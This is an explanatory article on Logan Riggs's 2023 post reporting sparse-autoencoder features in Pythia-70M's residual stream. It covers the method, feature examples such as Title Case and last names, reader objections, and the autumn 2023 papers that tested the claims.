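# Logan Riggs's 2023 post "Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream"

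## Sparse autoencoders and the first features found in Pythia-70M

*Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* is a short post by Logan Riggs, published in July 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers share early results. Riggs reported more than 3,000 features in the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model from the research collective EleutherAI. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation. Riggs used a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few parts, in the hope that a person can understand each part.

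Riggs wrote the post quickly, for readers who already knew the method, which had developed over the previous seven months. Only days earlier, Riggs had tried it on a different part of the same model.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Pythia-70M, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of 512 numbers for each one. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

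Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token on its own. Each MLP in Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through GeLU, a function that flattens negative sums to nearly zero, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to the result. The 2,048 results are the MLP activations for that token.

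Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A monosemantic neuron, which responds to one kind of input, is much easier to interpret. The residual stream poses a further problem because its 512 coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would change the coordinates completely but leave the model's behavior the same.

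Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features. Each feature is a direction in activation space with a numerical strength that changes from token to token. Researchers have to check whether a given feature stands for one concept.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation for why neurons don't match concepts one to one. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, because whenever one feature is on, every feature that overlaps with it looks slightly on too. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is off most of the time. The paper showed this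 in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always on, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

The superposition hypothesis is less secure now than it looked in 2023. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that architectural flaws and weak tools account for most of the apparent entanglement in InceptionV1, the image model that supplied many of the field's standard examples. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect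 superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but none in the MLP neurons, partly because interference everywhere would be too noisy. If that is right, the residual stream was a better place to look for hidden features than the MLP, where Riggs and the people before him started.

### How the autoencoder works

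The purpose of a sparse autoencoder is to undo superposition. The working assumption is that each activation vector x is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. Nobody knows the directions in advance, and the autoencoder has to learn them from millions of example vectors. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a paper with Riggs among its authors, write the network in two lines:

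c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

M has one row per feature, and each row is a direction of length one. The product Mx measures how far x points along each row, b adds a constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, c, is the list of strengths. The second line multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to give x̂, the reconstruction of x. The rows of M form the dictionary, and the researcher chooses the number of rows, usually a multiple of the width of x.

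Training adjusts M and b to lower the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … )

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths times a constant α that sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The rows need a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could double a row's length, halve the matching strength, and reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

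A small example shows what the penalty does. Take vectors with two entries and a dictionary of three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding 3 times the first direction to 4 times the second gives (3, 4) exactly, with strengths that sum to 7. Taking 5 times the third direction also gives (3, 4), with a sum of 5. The error is zero either way, so the single feature has the lower loss. No other exact combination has a lower sum, because the lengths of the pieces can't add up to less than the length of the whole vector, which is 5.

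The encoder needs its biases to reach this answer. The vector (3, 4) overlaps with all three directions, so Mx is (3, 4, 5). With b at zero, all three features switch on and the reconstruction is (6, 8), twice as long as it should be. The negative biases in b = (−3, −4, 0) switch off the first two features. The sums become (0, 0, 5), and the reconstruction is exact.

But the same biases apply to every input, and they make this encoder fail on the vector (3, 0), which is just the first feature at strength 3. The bias sets that feature's activation to zero, the third feature activates at 1.8 instead, and the reconstruction is (1.08, 1.44). Three directions in a plane must overlap heavily. In 512 or 2,048 dimensions, the overlaps can be small enough for a slightly negative bias to filter out the interference while keeping most real features active.

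Sharkey, who supervised the work of Cunningham and colleagues, later pointed out that the penalty should also make the strengths come out systematically too low. In the example with α = 1, the best strength for the third feature is 4.5 rather than 5, because lowering it by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.5. And if a model used the first two directions as separate features, but they nearly always appeared together in the proportion 3 to 4, the penalty would still be lower for the merged direction, so a low loss alone cannot show that a dictionary matches the parts the model uses.

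The encoder and decoder share the matrix M in this version. Cunningham and colleagues expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it, and sharing also halves the memory needed. They saw no loss of performance from sharing on the residual stream, but some on MLP activations. The encoder and decoder can also have separate weights, as they did in the version that started this line of work.

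### From toy data to small transformers

That version came from *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published in December 2022 while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They began with artificial data built from directions they already knew. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, built each data point from about five of them on average, and trained the autoencoder only on the sums. With a suitable α it learned directions very close to the originals, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than it needed to be. This slightly surprised the team, because an autoencoder might well have rebuilt the data accurately from a quite different set of directions.

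They measured closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. For each true feature, they took the highest cosine similarity to any feature in the learned dictionary, called the max cosine similarity (MCS). Averaging the MCS over all true features gives one score for the dictionary.

A language model comes with no list of true features to check against, so the team compared learned dictionaries with each other. They reasoned that two autoencoders trained from different random weights would be more likely to agree on true features than on errors, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. If both dictionaries have as many entries as the model has true features, both should find those features and match almost perfectly. A dictionary that is too small will learn only blends of features or the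 most common ones. One that is too large should find the true features and have entries left over, most of them "dead", meaning that they never activate. Dead entries point in more or less arbitrary directions and resemble nothing in the other dictionary. A feature that appears in both dictionaries is therefore more likely to be real.

The argument is good but limited, because it assumes that separate training runs go wrong independently. They may go wrong in the same way, and two dictionaries that had both just copied the model's neurons would match each other perfectly. A low MCS is even weaker evidence, since the other dictionary may just have missed a feature. Later research studied how far separately trained dictionaries agree.

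On a real model the results were unclear. The team trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and an MLP 1,024 neurons wide, and the average MCS between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4. Even a dictionary of about 100,000 entries had no dead entries. Taken at face value, this implied more than 100,000 features in a model whose residual stream is 256 numbers wide, but the team warned heavily against taking the figure that way. Sharkey later strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough, and he regretted publishing the figure because many readers took it too seriously.

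The follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, appeared in April 2023 and supports that suspicion. The same three researchers had shrunk the language model to a residual stream of 16 numbers and an MLP of 64 neurons, and the plots for real and artificial data looked much more alike. They estimated, "very, very tentatively", that the layer held between 512 and 1,024 features, and from a labelled subset they guessed that roughly 600 were easy to name. One activated on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". *Minor sparse coding update*, the slides behind the update by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, lists a random sample of 31 features. The sample includes features for Greek letters, decimal points in inequalities and the 9 in dates of the form 19xx. Six of the 31 are labelled "polysemantic", some with a question mark, and one of those combines an abbreviation for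 equations with fragments of words about the brain.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, but Hoagy Cunningham and Riggs rebuilt the toy-data experiments and released their own code in June 2023 with *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated those experiments. Two weeks later, Cunningham and Riggs had also reproduced the small-transformer results, on a model with a residual stream of 32 numbers and an MLP of 128 neurons. Conjecture's team had divided the sparsity penalty by the size of the dictionary, a step Sharkey has since called "pretty silly", and so had to search for a new α every time they changed the size. Cunningham and Riggs left out this step.

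The second replication also made MCS easier to interpret. One cluster of features had near-perfect matches in a larger dictionary, and another scored between about 0.25 and 0.4. Robert Huben, a collaborator, simulated random vectors and got the same lower cluster, so chance alone would produce scores in that range. An average can hide this split. As the dictionary grew from 512 to 2,048 entries, the average fell even though the number of well-matched features rose, because the number of unmatched and often unused entries rose faster.

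### The 600 features in the layer-2 MLP

The next step was to apply the method to a model that nobody had built to suit it. Riggs's *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, posted on 5 July 2023, reported on the MLP activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, taken just after the GeLU. This MLP is sixteen times as wide as the one in the June replication. Riggs expected it to have 8,000 to 16,000 features to learn and had evidence for a little over 600.

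For the last token of "Let u be f(8). Let w", nearly all feature strengths were zero. Two features accounted for most of the activation, one for the letter w at strength 4 and one for a single letter after "Let" at strength 7. Riggs then examined feature 52 at length. Its MCS was about 0.99, far higher than chance would give.

Riggs first ran 500,000 tokens of text through the model to find where feature 52 was strongest. It was strongest on dollar signs that open formulas in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. LaTeX uses a dollar sign at each end of a formula. In the top example, the feature reached 3.5 on one opening sign and 5 on the next, but it did not activate on closing signs.

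The examples that activate a feature most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. It might respond to LaTeX at high strength and to something unrelated at low strength, and someone who looked only at the top examples would miss this. Riggs therefore divided the range of strengths into bins and sampled text from each, a procedure he called "uniform examples". Most samples were still LaTeX, but one near the bottom, at 0.14, was the dollar sign in a mention of a $100 billion tariff.

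Riggs tested this hypothesis by writing new sentences. The word "sold" sharply reduced the feature's strength, while mathematical words raised it. He then put every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, in front of the phrase "for all" followed by a dollar sign. Only 97 tokens lowered the strength, and these were related to money. The tokens that raised it most were largely closing LaTeX dollar signs, along with some that Riggs could not explain. When tokens were tested alone, without context, those after the first on the list fit the hypothesis poorly, but this may not mean much because a single token is an unusual input for a language model.

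Context ablation tests which earlier words the feature depends on. Riggs deleted one token at a time, ran the shortened text through the model again, and recorded the change in the feature's strength at the last position. Deleting the final dollar sign in the top example reduced the strength from 5 to 0. This was almost bound to happen, because the last token then became "all", on which the feature is off anyway. Deleting an earlier closing dollar sign was more informative, because the final sign was still there but the feature's strength on it dropped from 5 to 3.5. Deleting "where", "let" or "for" had a similar effect, and the largest increase from any deletion was only 0.08. The feature evidently responds to mathematical context as well as to the dollar sign itself.

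Riggs described limits of the method a few days later in the comments under *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*. If either of two earlier words is enough to activate a feature, deleting them one at a time doesn't reveal that the feature depends on them. His texts were also only 25 tokens long, so the method couldn't detect dependence on more distant words.

Riggs used direction ablation to measure the feature's effect on the model's output. He subtracted the feature's direction times its strength from the MLP activations, ran the rest of the model, and compared the probabilities of the tokens that actually followed with and without the ablation. Only LaTeX-related tokens changed noticeably. Some became less likely and others more likely, so the feature affects predictions in LaTeX text, but this test does not show exactly how.

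Feature 52 would matter little if it only copied a single neuron, so Riggs counted the neurons that were active in all ten of its top examples. The count depended heavily on the threshold. Three neurons exceeded an activation of 0.5, while 60 exceeded their own 80th percentile. He estimated the number at somewhere between 3 and 80, possibly several hundred. He then looked at another dictionary, which had learned to copy the neurons. Most of its features correlated with only one neuron, and the one he inspected closely had a single large weight. He could not form a testable hypothesis about what that feature represented. The comparison favours feature 52, but it covers only one feature from each dictionary, and feature 52 was carefully chosen. Wes Gurnee, whom Riggs thanks for advice, had picked it out, and Riggs had deliberately chosen a feature that combines several neurons. Riggs also noted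 that some single neurons in the model are perfectly interpretable.

To guard against cherry-picking, Riggs went through the 70 features with the highest MCS, spending about two minutes on each. These are roughly a tenth of the 600, so the claim rests on MCS for most of the features, which justifies the word "tentatively" in the title.

Riggs listed two failures, both in tests of how features affect the model's output. The first was the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to show which next tokens the feature makes more likely. It gave nothing meaningful for the dollar-sign feature or for the ten features with the highest MCS. One possible reason is that an MLP feature's 2,048 numbers must pass through the MLP's output weights to reach the residual stream, and three more layers come after that. In the second test, Riggs searched for the tokens whose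 logits changed most under direction ablation and got nonsense. Such tests gave readable results only when he moved to the residual stream.

Most low-MCS features activated fewer than ten times, usually never, and Riggs could not inspect them. The others tended to look more polysemantic, with exceptions such as feature 1580, which affected only the word-piece after "rom", such as "berg" or "eters". After training more dictionaries on more data, Riggs added a note that he had found more low-MCS features that seemed meaningful, so one dictionary had picked up features that another had missed.

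## What the post reported about the residual stream

Riggs posted *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* on 8 July 2023, three days after the MLP results. His tests of how features affect the model's output worked much better than they had on the MLP. He called the effect of ablation "intuitive & strong", and several of the logit-lens lists were readable.

Riggs warned in the first line that he still had to compare the results with baselines. The post is a series of screenshots with a line or two about each. Most of the technical details come from the comments, where Riggs answered questions about how the experiment worked from Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who posts as StefanHex.

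### The setup and its gaps

Riggs took the vectors from the residual stream just after layer 2, the third layer, since numbering starts at zero. At that point a token's vector is its embedding, the fixed vector that the model looks up for the token, plus whatever the first three layers have added. The text came from Neel Nanda's *pile-10k*, the first 10,000 items of the Pile, the English-language text collection on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. As before, Riggs cut the passages to 25 tokens. He did not say whether he used the same text to train the autoencoders and to look for examples.

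Riggs trained dictionaries with 1, 2, 4 and 8 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Each larger dictionary learned more features, as measured by MCS. The examples come from the 4x dictionary, which he described as having "2k" features.

A feature in the residual stream has the same width as the stream, so Riggs could multiply it directly by the output matrix to get a logit-lens score for each token. For a direction of length one, this score is the length of the token's row in the matrix times the cosine of the angle between the row and the direction. A token with a very long row can therefore rank high for a feature it has little to do with. Before applying the lens, Riggs removed several such tokens on a tip from Gurnee. He suspected that their rows were long because the tokenizer never produces them. The lens also skips every layer after layer 2, so it shows only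 a feature's direct effect on the output.

It is unclear why Riggs, after naming the model as Pythia-70M, added "(actually named 160M!)", since these are two different models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists the 70M model with 6 layers and a width of 512, and the 160M model with 12 layers and a width of 768. Four times the width is 2,048 for the smaller model and 3,072 for the larger, so "2k" fits the smaller. EleutherAI renamed its models in January 2023, but the old names were 19M and 125M according to the model card *pythia-70m-v0*, so the renaming does not explain the remark.

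The headline figure of more than 3,000 features is also puzzling, because a dictionary of about 2,000 entries cannot contain that many. On Pythia-70M the four dictionaries would have 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 entries, so only the largest could hold them. Riggs did not say which dictionary or dictionaries he had counted, or how he decided which entries counted as features.

Riggs also didn't report the sparsity coefficient α, the reconstruction error or how many features are active on a typical token. Without these, a reader can't tell how much of the residual stream the features account for. A dictionary could contain hundreds of readable features and still leave a large part of every vector unexplained.

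The missing baselines matter just as much, because some random directions and some of the stream's own coordinates might also look readable to a person who wants to find a pattern. Cunningham's *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023) gave a first comparison nine days later. The only outside support Riggs cited was a recent paper that had found similar features in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Dictionary learning on BERT goes back at least to *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021).

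### Words and word pairs

Riggs described most of the features as representing a single word or a few words combined, such as "not" and "'t". Ablating one of these features affected the model's bigram statistics, meaning its predictions about which token follows a given token.

This effect makes sense, but it is a modest discovery. The embedding of "not" is in the stream from the start, and a model can predict a good deal about the next word from the current word alone. An autoencoder that recovers embeddings has mostly recovered the vocabulary, which is already in the model's embedding table. Combining "not" with "'t" is slightly more of a discovery, since the two tokens mean the same thing in "do not" and "don't", but their embeddings may already have been similar.

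The feature "On" seems to be of this kind. Its logit lens favoured tokens that complete a word or phrase beginning with "on". Riggs read off "on behalf", "oncology", "onyx", "onshore" and "onstage". He also read off "onblur", which he guessed was JavaScript; it is an event handler that runs when part of a web page loses focus. A few entries puzzled him, such as "oneday", which would have to be split into "on" and "eday". The list is good evidence that the direction raises the scores of tokens that often come after "on", but it gives no evidence about which inputs activate the feature.

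### Languages, formats and names

Riggs picked out the remaining examples because he found them more interesting, so they do not represent the dictionary as a whole.

Riggs labelled one feature "German Feature?" and showed its uniform examples and logit lens. Heimersheim described it as active mostly when the current token is clearly part of a German word. The uniform examples help rule out a feature that also responds weakly to Dutch, or to any foreign text. Still, many word pieces occur mainly in German, so the current token alone might activate the feature. Riggs reported no context ablation for it.

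Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer websites whose pages in the Pile start with a "Q", a colon and two line breaks. When Riggs deleted the "Q", the Stack Exchange feature became much weaker at the later token he was measuring, so attention must have carried information from the start of the text to that token. It is less certain that the feature stands for Stack Exchange in particular, because an interview transcript or a page of frequently asked questions can start the same way, and Riggs did not report trying one.

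Riggs used direction ablation to test the feature for Title Case (the headline style that capitalises most words). When he subtracted the feature from the residual stream, the log-probability of the token " Of" fell by 4, and other text in Title Case also became harder to predict. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are in this field, a fall of 4 divides the probability by about 55, which would reduce a probability of 55% to 1%. "Of" is rarely capitalised outside titles, so the result fits the label well.

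This is the only effect size in the post, and it is large. But it comes from one token, probably picked because the change was so visible, and Riggs gave neither the starting probability nor an average over many titles. He also ran no control. Subtracting another direction of the same size might have damaged the prediction too, though it would be surprising if a random direction had damaged Title Case in particular.

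Deleting the first name weakened the last-name feature on the surname. The logit lens showed the feature promoting "Jr" and "Sr", which often follow a surname, and endings such as "hoff" and "worth", which complete one. Riggs concluded that the feature marks the first token of a last name. This would explain the endings, because a tokenizer often splits a surname into pieces and the model must predict the rest. The promoted tokens also included an opening bracket followed by a backslash and an @ sign, which Riggs explained as the start of a social media handle.

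Riggs called another feature "[word] and [word]". Its logit lens results included "alike" and "respectively", which fit well after a pair of words joined by "and", as in "young and old alike". He was "not positive about the rest". He used context ablation on this feature, and the ablation results came up again in the comments.

The last label was "Beginning & End of First Sentence?". This label is hard to test because the first token of a passage both begins the first sentence and is in the first position, and the feature might depend on either. In 25-token passages, the first sentence can also take up most of the text.

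### Objections in the comments

Heimersheim's main concern was whether a feature merely reflects the embedding of the current token. He was most impressed by "[word] and [word]", because a word's embedding holds no information about the words before it, so the model must have computed this feature and stored it. That mattered to him because deception and the other things safety researchers want to detect are not in the embeddings either. He thought the case for Title Case was weaker, because the feature might be mostly the embedding of a capitalised word that is usually written in lower case.

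Riggs replied that if deleting an earlier token changes a feature's strength at the last token, the feature cannot be just the embedding. This argument is sound for Pythia because Biderman and colleagues used rotary position embeddings, which act inside the attention calculation and add nothing to the residual stream. A given token therefore enters the stream as the same vector regardless of its position or the text before it, and only attention can make that vector depend on earlier text.

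The Stack Exchange feature passes this test. The last-name feature partly passes, since Riggs said it keeps roughly half its strength when the surname stands alone. One would expect about this result if some tokens are recognisable as surnames by themselves and a first name adds evidence. In that case, the feature would combine information in the embedding with information the model computes from context.

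Riggs did not claim that Title Case passes, and the drop for " Of" can't show whether it does, because a direction that came straight from the embedding of a capitalised word could also make " Of" more likely.

Riggs conceded that context ablation misses either-or dependencies, so it might not have settled the question either. For example, removing one capitalised word from a headline leaves several others that still show the text is a title. Putting all the earlier words into lower case and leaving the last one unchanged would have been more informative.

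The first-sentence feature did not respond to context ablation. Riggs suggested that this was because deleting the first word only makes the second word the new first word. Similarly, a sentence that loses one word still has an end. So the lack of an effect doesn't show that the feature comes from the embedding. If the feature tracks position, it can't come from the embedding alone, because the embedding contains no positional information. Riggs said he had not studied the question rigorously.

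Another reader suggested describing "[word] and [word]" more simply as "the previous token is ' and'". It might belong to a family of features that record which token came just before. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, rely on such records at each position to find earlier places where the current token occurred and predict whatever came next.

Riggs thought this was mostly right, but added that deleting the word before "and" sometimes had a significant effect, which a pure record of the previous token would not explain. He was unsure when that word mattered or why. The logit lens result, that "alike" and "respectively" become more likely after "and" plus a word, fits both descriptions. In both, the feature depends on an earlier token, so Heimersheim's point about it holds.

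The same reader suspected that "and" had turned up early because it is so common, and that training on ordinary documents finds frequent features first. Riggs agreed that the method favours features that are frequent in the dataset, and said it also favours those that matter a lot for reconstruction. Both effects follow from the loss function. Suppose a feature is perpendicular to all the others and appears at strength s on a fraction p of tokens. Leaving it out of the dictionary adds s² to the squared error each time it appears, or ps² per token on average. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, including a feature with strength 2 on one token in 50 lowers the average squared error by 0.08, the same amount as including a feature with strength 20 on one token in 5,000.

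Riggs gave the feature for the first sentence as an example of one that matters for reconstruction. It had the highest MCS across many layers and model sizes, and it appeared to correspond to what Tim Dettmers had called emergent outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with extremely large values. Riggs said he still had to show this.

### The two aims

Riggs wrote that he could spend half an hour or several hours working out exactly what each feature responds to, but that this was "not important". He cared instead about having a decomposition that faithfully represents the original activations and makes it simple to specify traits that people want in a model, such as honesty.

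Riggs described the first property as low reconstruction loss with "minimal effect on perplexity". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. To measure the effect, a researcher replaces the stream at layer 2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers and compares the perplexity with the original. This is a stricter test than reconstruction error alone, because even a small error can make predictions much worse if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on. Riggs's earlier post listed a low difference in perplexity among its goals for future work. The new post gives no figure for the difference, and his wording doesn't make clear whether he had measured it by then. Cunningham and colleagues published a measurement that autumn.

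None of the examples bears on the second aim. They concern words, names, formats and a language, and Riggs did not use any of them to give the model a trait. His remark about rigour is also hard to reconcile with this aim, because anyone who wants to make a model honest by adjusting an "honesty" feature needs to know that the feature responds to honesty rather than, say, the vocabulary of people who talk about honesty. The preference for frequent features may be another obstacle, since honesty and deception are probably much rarer than the word "and" in 25-token excerpts from the Pile.

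Later in July, a comment on *Open problems in activation engineering* gave an initial second-hand report of steering with such directions. Riggs and Julie Steele had found some effect when they used a direction that activates on curse words to make the model's text more aggressive.

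## How the claims were tested in the autumn 2023 papers

Riggs posted his results without baselines. Hoagy Cunningham published a first comparison on 17 July 2023 to quantify what Riggs had seen. Two longer papers followed in the autumn, one with Riggs as a joint first author and one from Anthropic.

### Scoring features with language models

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year for explaining single neurons. One language model writes an explanation of a feature, and another tests the explanation.

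Cunningham took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and picked the 20 fragments with the highest average strength for a given feature. GPT-4 received five of these, along with the feature's strength on each token, and suggested what the feature responds to, such as legal terminology. GPT-3.5 then received the explanation and ten new fragments, without the strengths, and predicted the strength on every token. The feature was strong on five of the ten fragments. The other five were chosen at random from fragments in which the feature's strength varied at least a little. The autointerpretation score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths across all ten fragments, or 640 tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true strengths, and a score near 0 means they barely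 track them.

A feature can score low because its explanation is poor. GPT-4 described one feature as the dollar sign in financial data, and the feature scored 0.38. In one list of prices, the feature's strength was 5.5 on a pound sign, 3.7 on a euro sign and 4.9 on a dollar sign. Cunningham thought an explanation that included other currencies would have scored higher.

That feature came from the MLP activations in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, where the learned features scored higher than single neurons, random directions, and the directions found by two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of each other. The first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components were easy to interpret, but the rest were no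 better than neurons.

The comparison could have been unfair, because a sparse autoencoder's negative biases set weak activations to zero and the other methods don't filter them out. So Cunningham removed the biases, and the learned features still scored higher than the neurons and random directions. Adding similar biases to the random directions made no noticeable difference. The learned features' advantage in the combined score therefore came mostly from their directions. Without the biases, however, the explanations were almost useless for predicting how the features varied within random fragments.

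### A misleading average on the residual stream

Cunningham then scored features from the residual stream at layer 2, where Riggs had found the "really strong" ones. On average, these features scored no higher than the stream's 512 coordinates. The coordinates also scored well above random directions, which was odd because they should have no special status.

Cunningham traced both results to how the score mixes two kinds of fragment. Some directions in the residual stream stay strong throughout a passage. Suppose one has strengths of 8, 10, 8 and 10 on four tokens from a passage full of numbers, and 0, 2, 0 and 2 on four tokens of ordinary prose. Given the explanation "numbers and lists", GPT-3.5 might predict 10 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second. The correlation over all eight tokens is 0.97, even though the predictions capture none of the variation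 within each passage. A few of the best-scoring directions behaved roughly like this on numerical text.

When Cunningham scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, the learned features beat every baseline on both. Scoring them separately is a reasonable correction if the aim is to understand what the model computes from one token to the next. But Cunningham made this correction after seeing the combined result, and it gives little credit to directions that track the subject or format of a passage. For example, a direction that records whether a passage is mostly numbers is also interpretable, and that information is useful to a language model.

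The results also bear on Riggs's use of MCS to pick out features. Features that two dictionaries had learned almost identically scored higher than the rest. GPT-4's explanations for some of them were the indefinite article "a" and the word "as" in comparisons. Cunningham suggested that such features might match so closely because they are simple and very common, so the autoencoder has many chances to learn them precisely. If so, a high MCS would still be a sign that a feature is real, but researchers who sorted by MCS would see unusually easy features.

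### The September paper

Cunningham and colleagues extended the test to every layer of Pythia-70M, with 150 features for each method. Their dictionaries for this comparison had twice as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. The learned features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the learned features had almost no advantage.

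The autoencoders may work less well in later layers, but the scoring procedure also probably underrates features there, because GPT-4 sees only the text that activates a feature, and late features are often easier to explain by the tokens they promote. Language models also had trouble spotting patterns that depend on the previous or next token. Riggs's "[word] and [word]" feature depends on such a pattern, so it could have scored badly even though Riggs and his readers largely agreed on what it did.

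To check the problem Cunningham had run into in July, the authors computed scores from random fragments alone. All the scores fell substantially, but the learned features stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. They also limited PCA and ICA to as many active directions per token as the autoencoder used, but this accounted for only a small fraction of the gap.

They also listed the first five features of the layer-1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, so nobody had chosen these five for seeming interpretable. GPT-4 explained them as parts of names, actions by a subject or object, the letter W, the number 5, and legal terms. The score measures how well someone can predict a feature from its explanation. Scores ran from −0.11 for the actions to 0.57 for the number 5, and averaged about 0.31. The explanation of the number 5 feature said that it also responds, more weakly, to personal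 names and some nouns. Because an explanation may list two unrelated things, a good score doesn't prove that a feature is monosemantic.

The scores also don't show that the model has more features than dimensions. Dictionaries with fewer entries than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. There is better evidence for Riggs's large numbers: residual-stream dictionaries could have at least four times as many entries as the stream has dimensions before some entries stopped activating. That makes 2,048 working entries plausible for Pythia-70M, although active entries aren't necessarily readable.

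Cunningham and colleagues found the stream's coordinates no more interpretable than random directions, which contradicts the July post. They did not explain the discrepancy, but they had set negative values to zero for both of these baselines, which may have changed the scores. The paper's result makes the learned features look better by comparison than the post's result does, so it would be useful to know which is right.

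### Apostrophes and indirect objects

Riggs had illustrated the Title Case feature with a single token whose probability fell. The paper describes a feature that activates on apostrophes in more detail. The authors plotted how often each token appeared at each activation strength. Apostrophes accounted for most activations, especially the strong ones, and similar punctuation accounted for some of the weaker ones. When they ablated the feature, the token whose logit fell most was "s", which follows an apostrophe in possessives and in words such as "let's".

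The team found this feature by looking for the features that activated most on an apostrophe in one test sentence. The top result was a feature for one of the stream's unusually large coordinates, followed by one for the apostrophe in names such as O'Brien. Other apostrophe features responded to contexts such as "I'll" and "don't". These features help to answer Heimersheim's worry that residual-stream features might only repeat the current token's embedding, since the apostrophe's embedding is the same in all these cases.

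For comparison, the researchers looked for the single coordinate that best represented apostrophes. Many of its strongest activations were on apostrophes, but its middle and lower activations were mostly on other things. Someone who saw only the top examples would have given it the same label as the learned feature.

A separate experiment tested whether a few features account for a particular behaviour. Pythia-410M had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier, and the researchers replaced some of its feature strengths with those from a sentence containing a different name. Changing the model's answer by a given amount took fewer and smaller edits with the learned features than with PCA, although errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction limited how closely the final predictions could match those for the other sentence.

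### The cost in perplexity

Riggs had written in *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* that a useful decomposition should have "minimal effect on perplexity". When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at the same layer of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or about 0.47 nats (natural-log units) per token. Equivalently, the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell from 4% to 2.5%.

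This is a large effect. The reconstruction omitted or distorted something the later layers need, and inspecting the readable features cannot reveal what it was. The authors accepted that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in a layer, and proposed training future autoencoders to minimise the change in the model's output instead of the reconstruction error.

The figure doesn't directly refute Riggs, because the dictionary may not have been the one he used in July. The paper does not give the dictionary's size or sparsity coefficient, both of which affect the reconstruction. It reports a smooth trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, so a less sparse dictionary would have disturbed the model less. Still, this is the nearest published test of Riggs's first aim, and the autoencoder did not meet it.

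### Anthropic's one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a much simpler model far more thoroughly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained autoencoders on its MLP activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. MLP features in a one-layer model affect the logits almost directly, which avoids the difficulty Riggs had when he applied the logit lens to an MLP with three more layers above it.

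Huben (2023) described the differences between the two teams' methods in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. The largest was in the amount of data, as Anthropic trained its autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, at least 160 times as many as the 5 to 50 million that Cunningham and colleagues had used. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret.

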